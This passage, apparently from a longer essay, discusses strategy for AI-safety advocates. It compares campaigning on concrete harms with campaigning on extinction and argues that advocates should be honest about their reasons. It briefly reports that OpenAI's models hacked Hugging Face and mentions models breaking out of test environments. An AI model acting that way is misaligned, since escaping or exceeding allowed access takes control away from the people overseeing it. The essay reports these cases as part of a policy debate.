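Some advocates who care most about extinction think they should talk about something else first, because they don't expect talking about extinction to organise the public. They argued on AI safety forums in 2026 that lobbyists win when few voters are watching, and that only an organised public can protect a safeguard while politicians draft it and after it becomes law.

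Advocates' best evidence comes from a randomised experiment that the research group Social Change Lab ran with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. The experiment scored how willing people were to act after reading about different AI harms. Environmental damage scored 100, job loss 58 and extinction 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, which gives some support to blaming companies. But the harms differed in much more than who was to blame, and people who anger easily may also be people who sign petitions.

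Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that a strategy based on concrete harms "creates the conditions for successful regulatory change", but their ranking of messages can't support a claim about whether laws change. *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?* argues more modestly that the populist movement is coming anyway, so advocates might as well help direct it.

Supporters of this strategy hope that a law about a familiar harm will later expand to cover others. They point to Britain's Online Safety Act, which covers far more than the harmful posts that first led many campaigners to demand it. Similarly, a law requiring companies to test whether chatbots are safe for children might later expand to require tests of frontier models for all other risks. This is possible, but testing how a chatbot talks to a lonely teenager doesn't show whether a model can break out of its test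 environment, so advocates would have to win a requirement for that kind of test separately.

Opponents on the forums replied that the measures they want, such as an international pause, are so drastic that politicians will adopt them only if they understand the danger, and that talking about water use or deepfakes makes it harder to understand. They also argued that halting the most advanced AI would limit many familiar harms too, while the race to superintelligence could continue unaffected even if those harms were fixed.

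Hoes and Gilardi's experiments don't settle this argument, because they tested whether extinction crowds out present harms, and the forum critics fear the reverse.

Advocates who refuse the coalition can also lose potential supporters. One reader who thought extinction fears were massively overblown wouldn't join a movement devoted to them, but would join one about harms that are already visible. That person could still support incident reporting.

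### Reckless companies and uncontrollable machines

Advocates can combine the two frames by saying that companies are racing to build systems they can't control. VandeHei and Allen do this when they write that AI companies don't trust themselves or each other in an unregulated race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) also lists loss of control among the risks that a commercially driven "race to the bottom" can make worse.

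This message answers several of the objections. It presents the technology as dangerous no matter who controls it, so it doesn't imply that better executives would be enough, and it still holds the company responsible. Carro and Lagnado found that people can blame both the company and the machine. Someone who doubts half of the message can still accept the other half and support outside testing, though probably not a ban.

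Accusing a company of racing is safer than accusing it of greed, because companies race for reasons besides profit. Amodei, for example, says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Motives are also hard to prove, and carelessness alone seems to attract plenty of blame, so advocates probably lose little by describing what a company did without saying why.

Sacks pointed to a weakness in the claim about a race when he told Amodei to slow down if he wanted to. Companies do have some freedom to do this. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks, and Kahn reports that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after its models hacked Hugging Face. Advocates would be exaggerating if they said that competition makes any delay impossible. They can say that a delay of a few weeks is much less than they are asking for, and that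 one company's pause doesn't bind its rivals.

The combined message seems best for a general audience, but this judgement rests on indirect evidence. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, the statement closest to it did no better than statements about machines alone.

### Whether advocates may choose a reason because it persuades

John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, told Transformer that his primary concern is extinction but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". An advocate with several real worries can honestly choose which to mention first, but claiming a worry they don't have, or hiding what they want the law to do, would be dishonest.

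Advocates can test whether an argument is honest by asking whether they would still want the law if the stated reason were the only one. Someone who fears extinction, and who also thinks companies shouldn't mark their own safety tests, can honestly campaign about the tests. It would be dishonest for someone who doesn't care about water to oppose a data centre over its water use in the hope of slowing AI down. That tactic can also fail in practice, because if the developer agrees to recycle the water, the campaigner has to give up or find a new complaint.

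By this test, McCoy can honestly attack unaccountable billionaires, because he believes they are the underlying problem. A researcher who thinks the labs are full of sincere people would be lying if they used the same words, but could still say that competition makes sincere people take risks.

Hiding their reasons is especially dangerous for AI safety advocates. Transformer quotes Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, saying that outsiders find it hard to know how far to trust the field's stated motives. Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is about hidden motives, and it would be more believable if he caught an advocate concealing one.

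Advocates also have to be honest about the people they blame. In April 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who, according to Transformer, had written about the risk of extinction, and strangers who disliked AI executives cheered the attack online. Either frame can feed that kind of anger, so advocates have good reason to criticize only conduct they can document and to ask people to support a law.

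Giving the main reason may put off fewer voters than advocates fear. When a volunteer for Alex Bores warned voters about losing control of AI, most stayed for the whole conversation.
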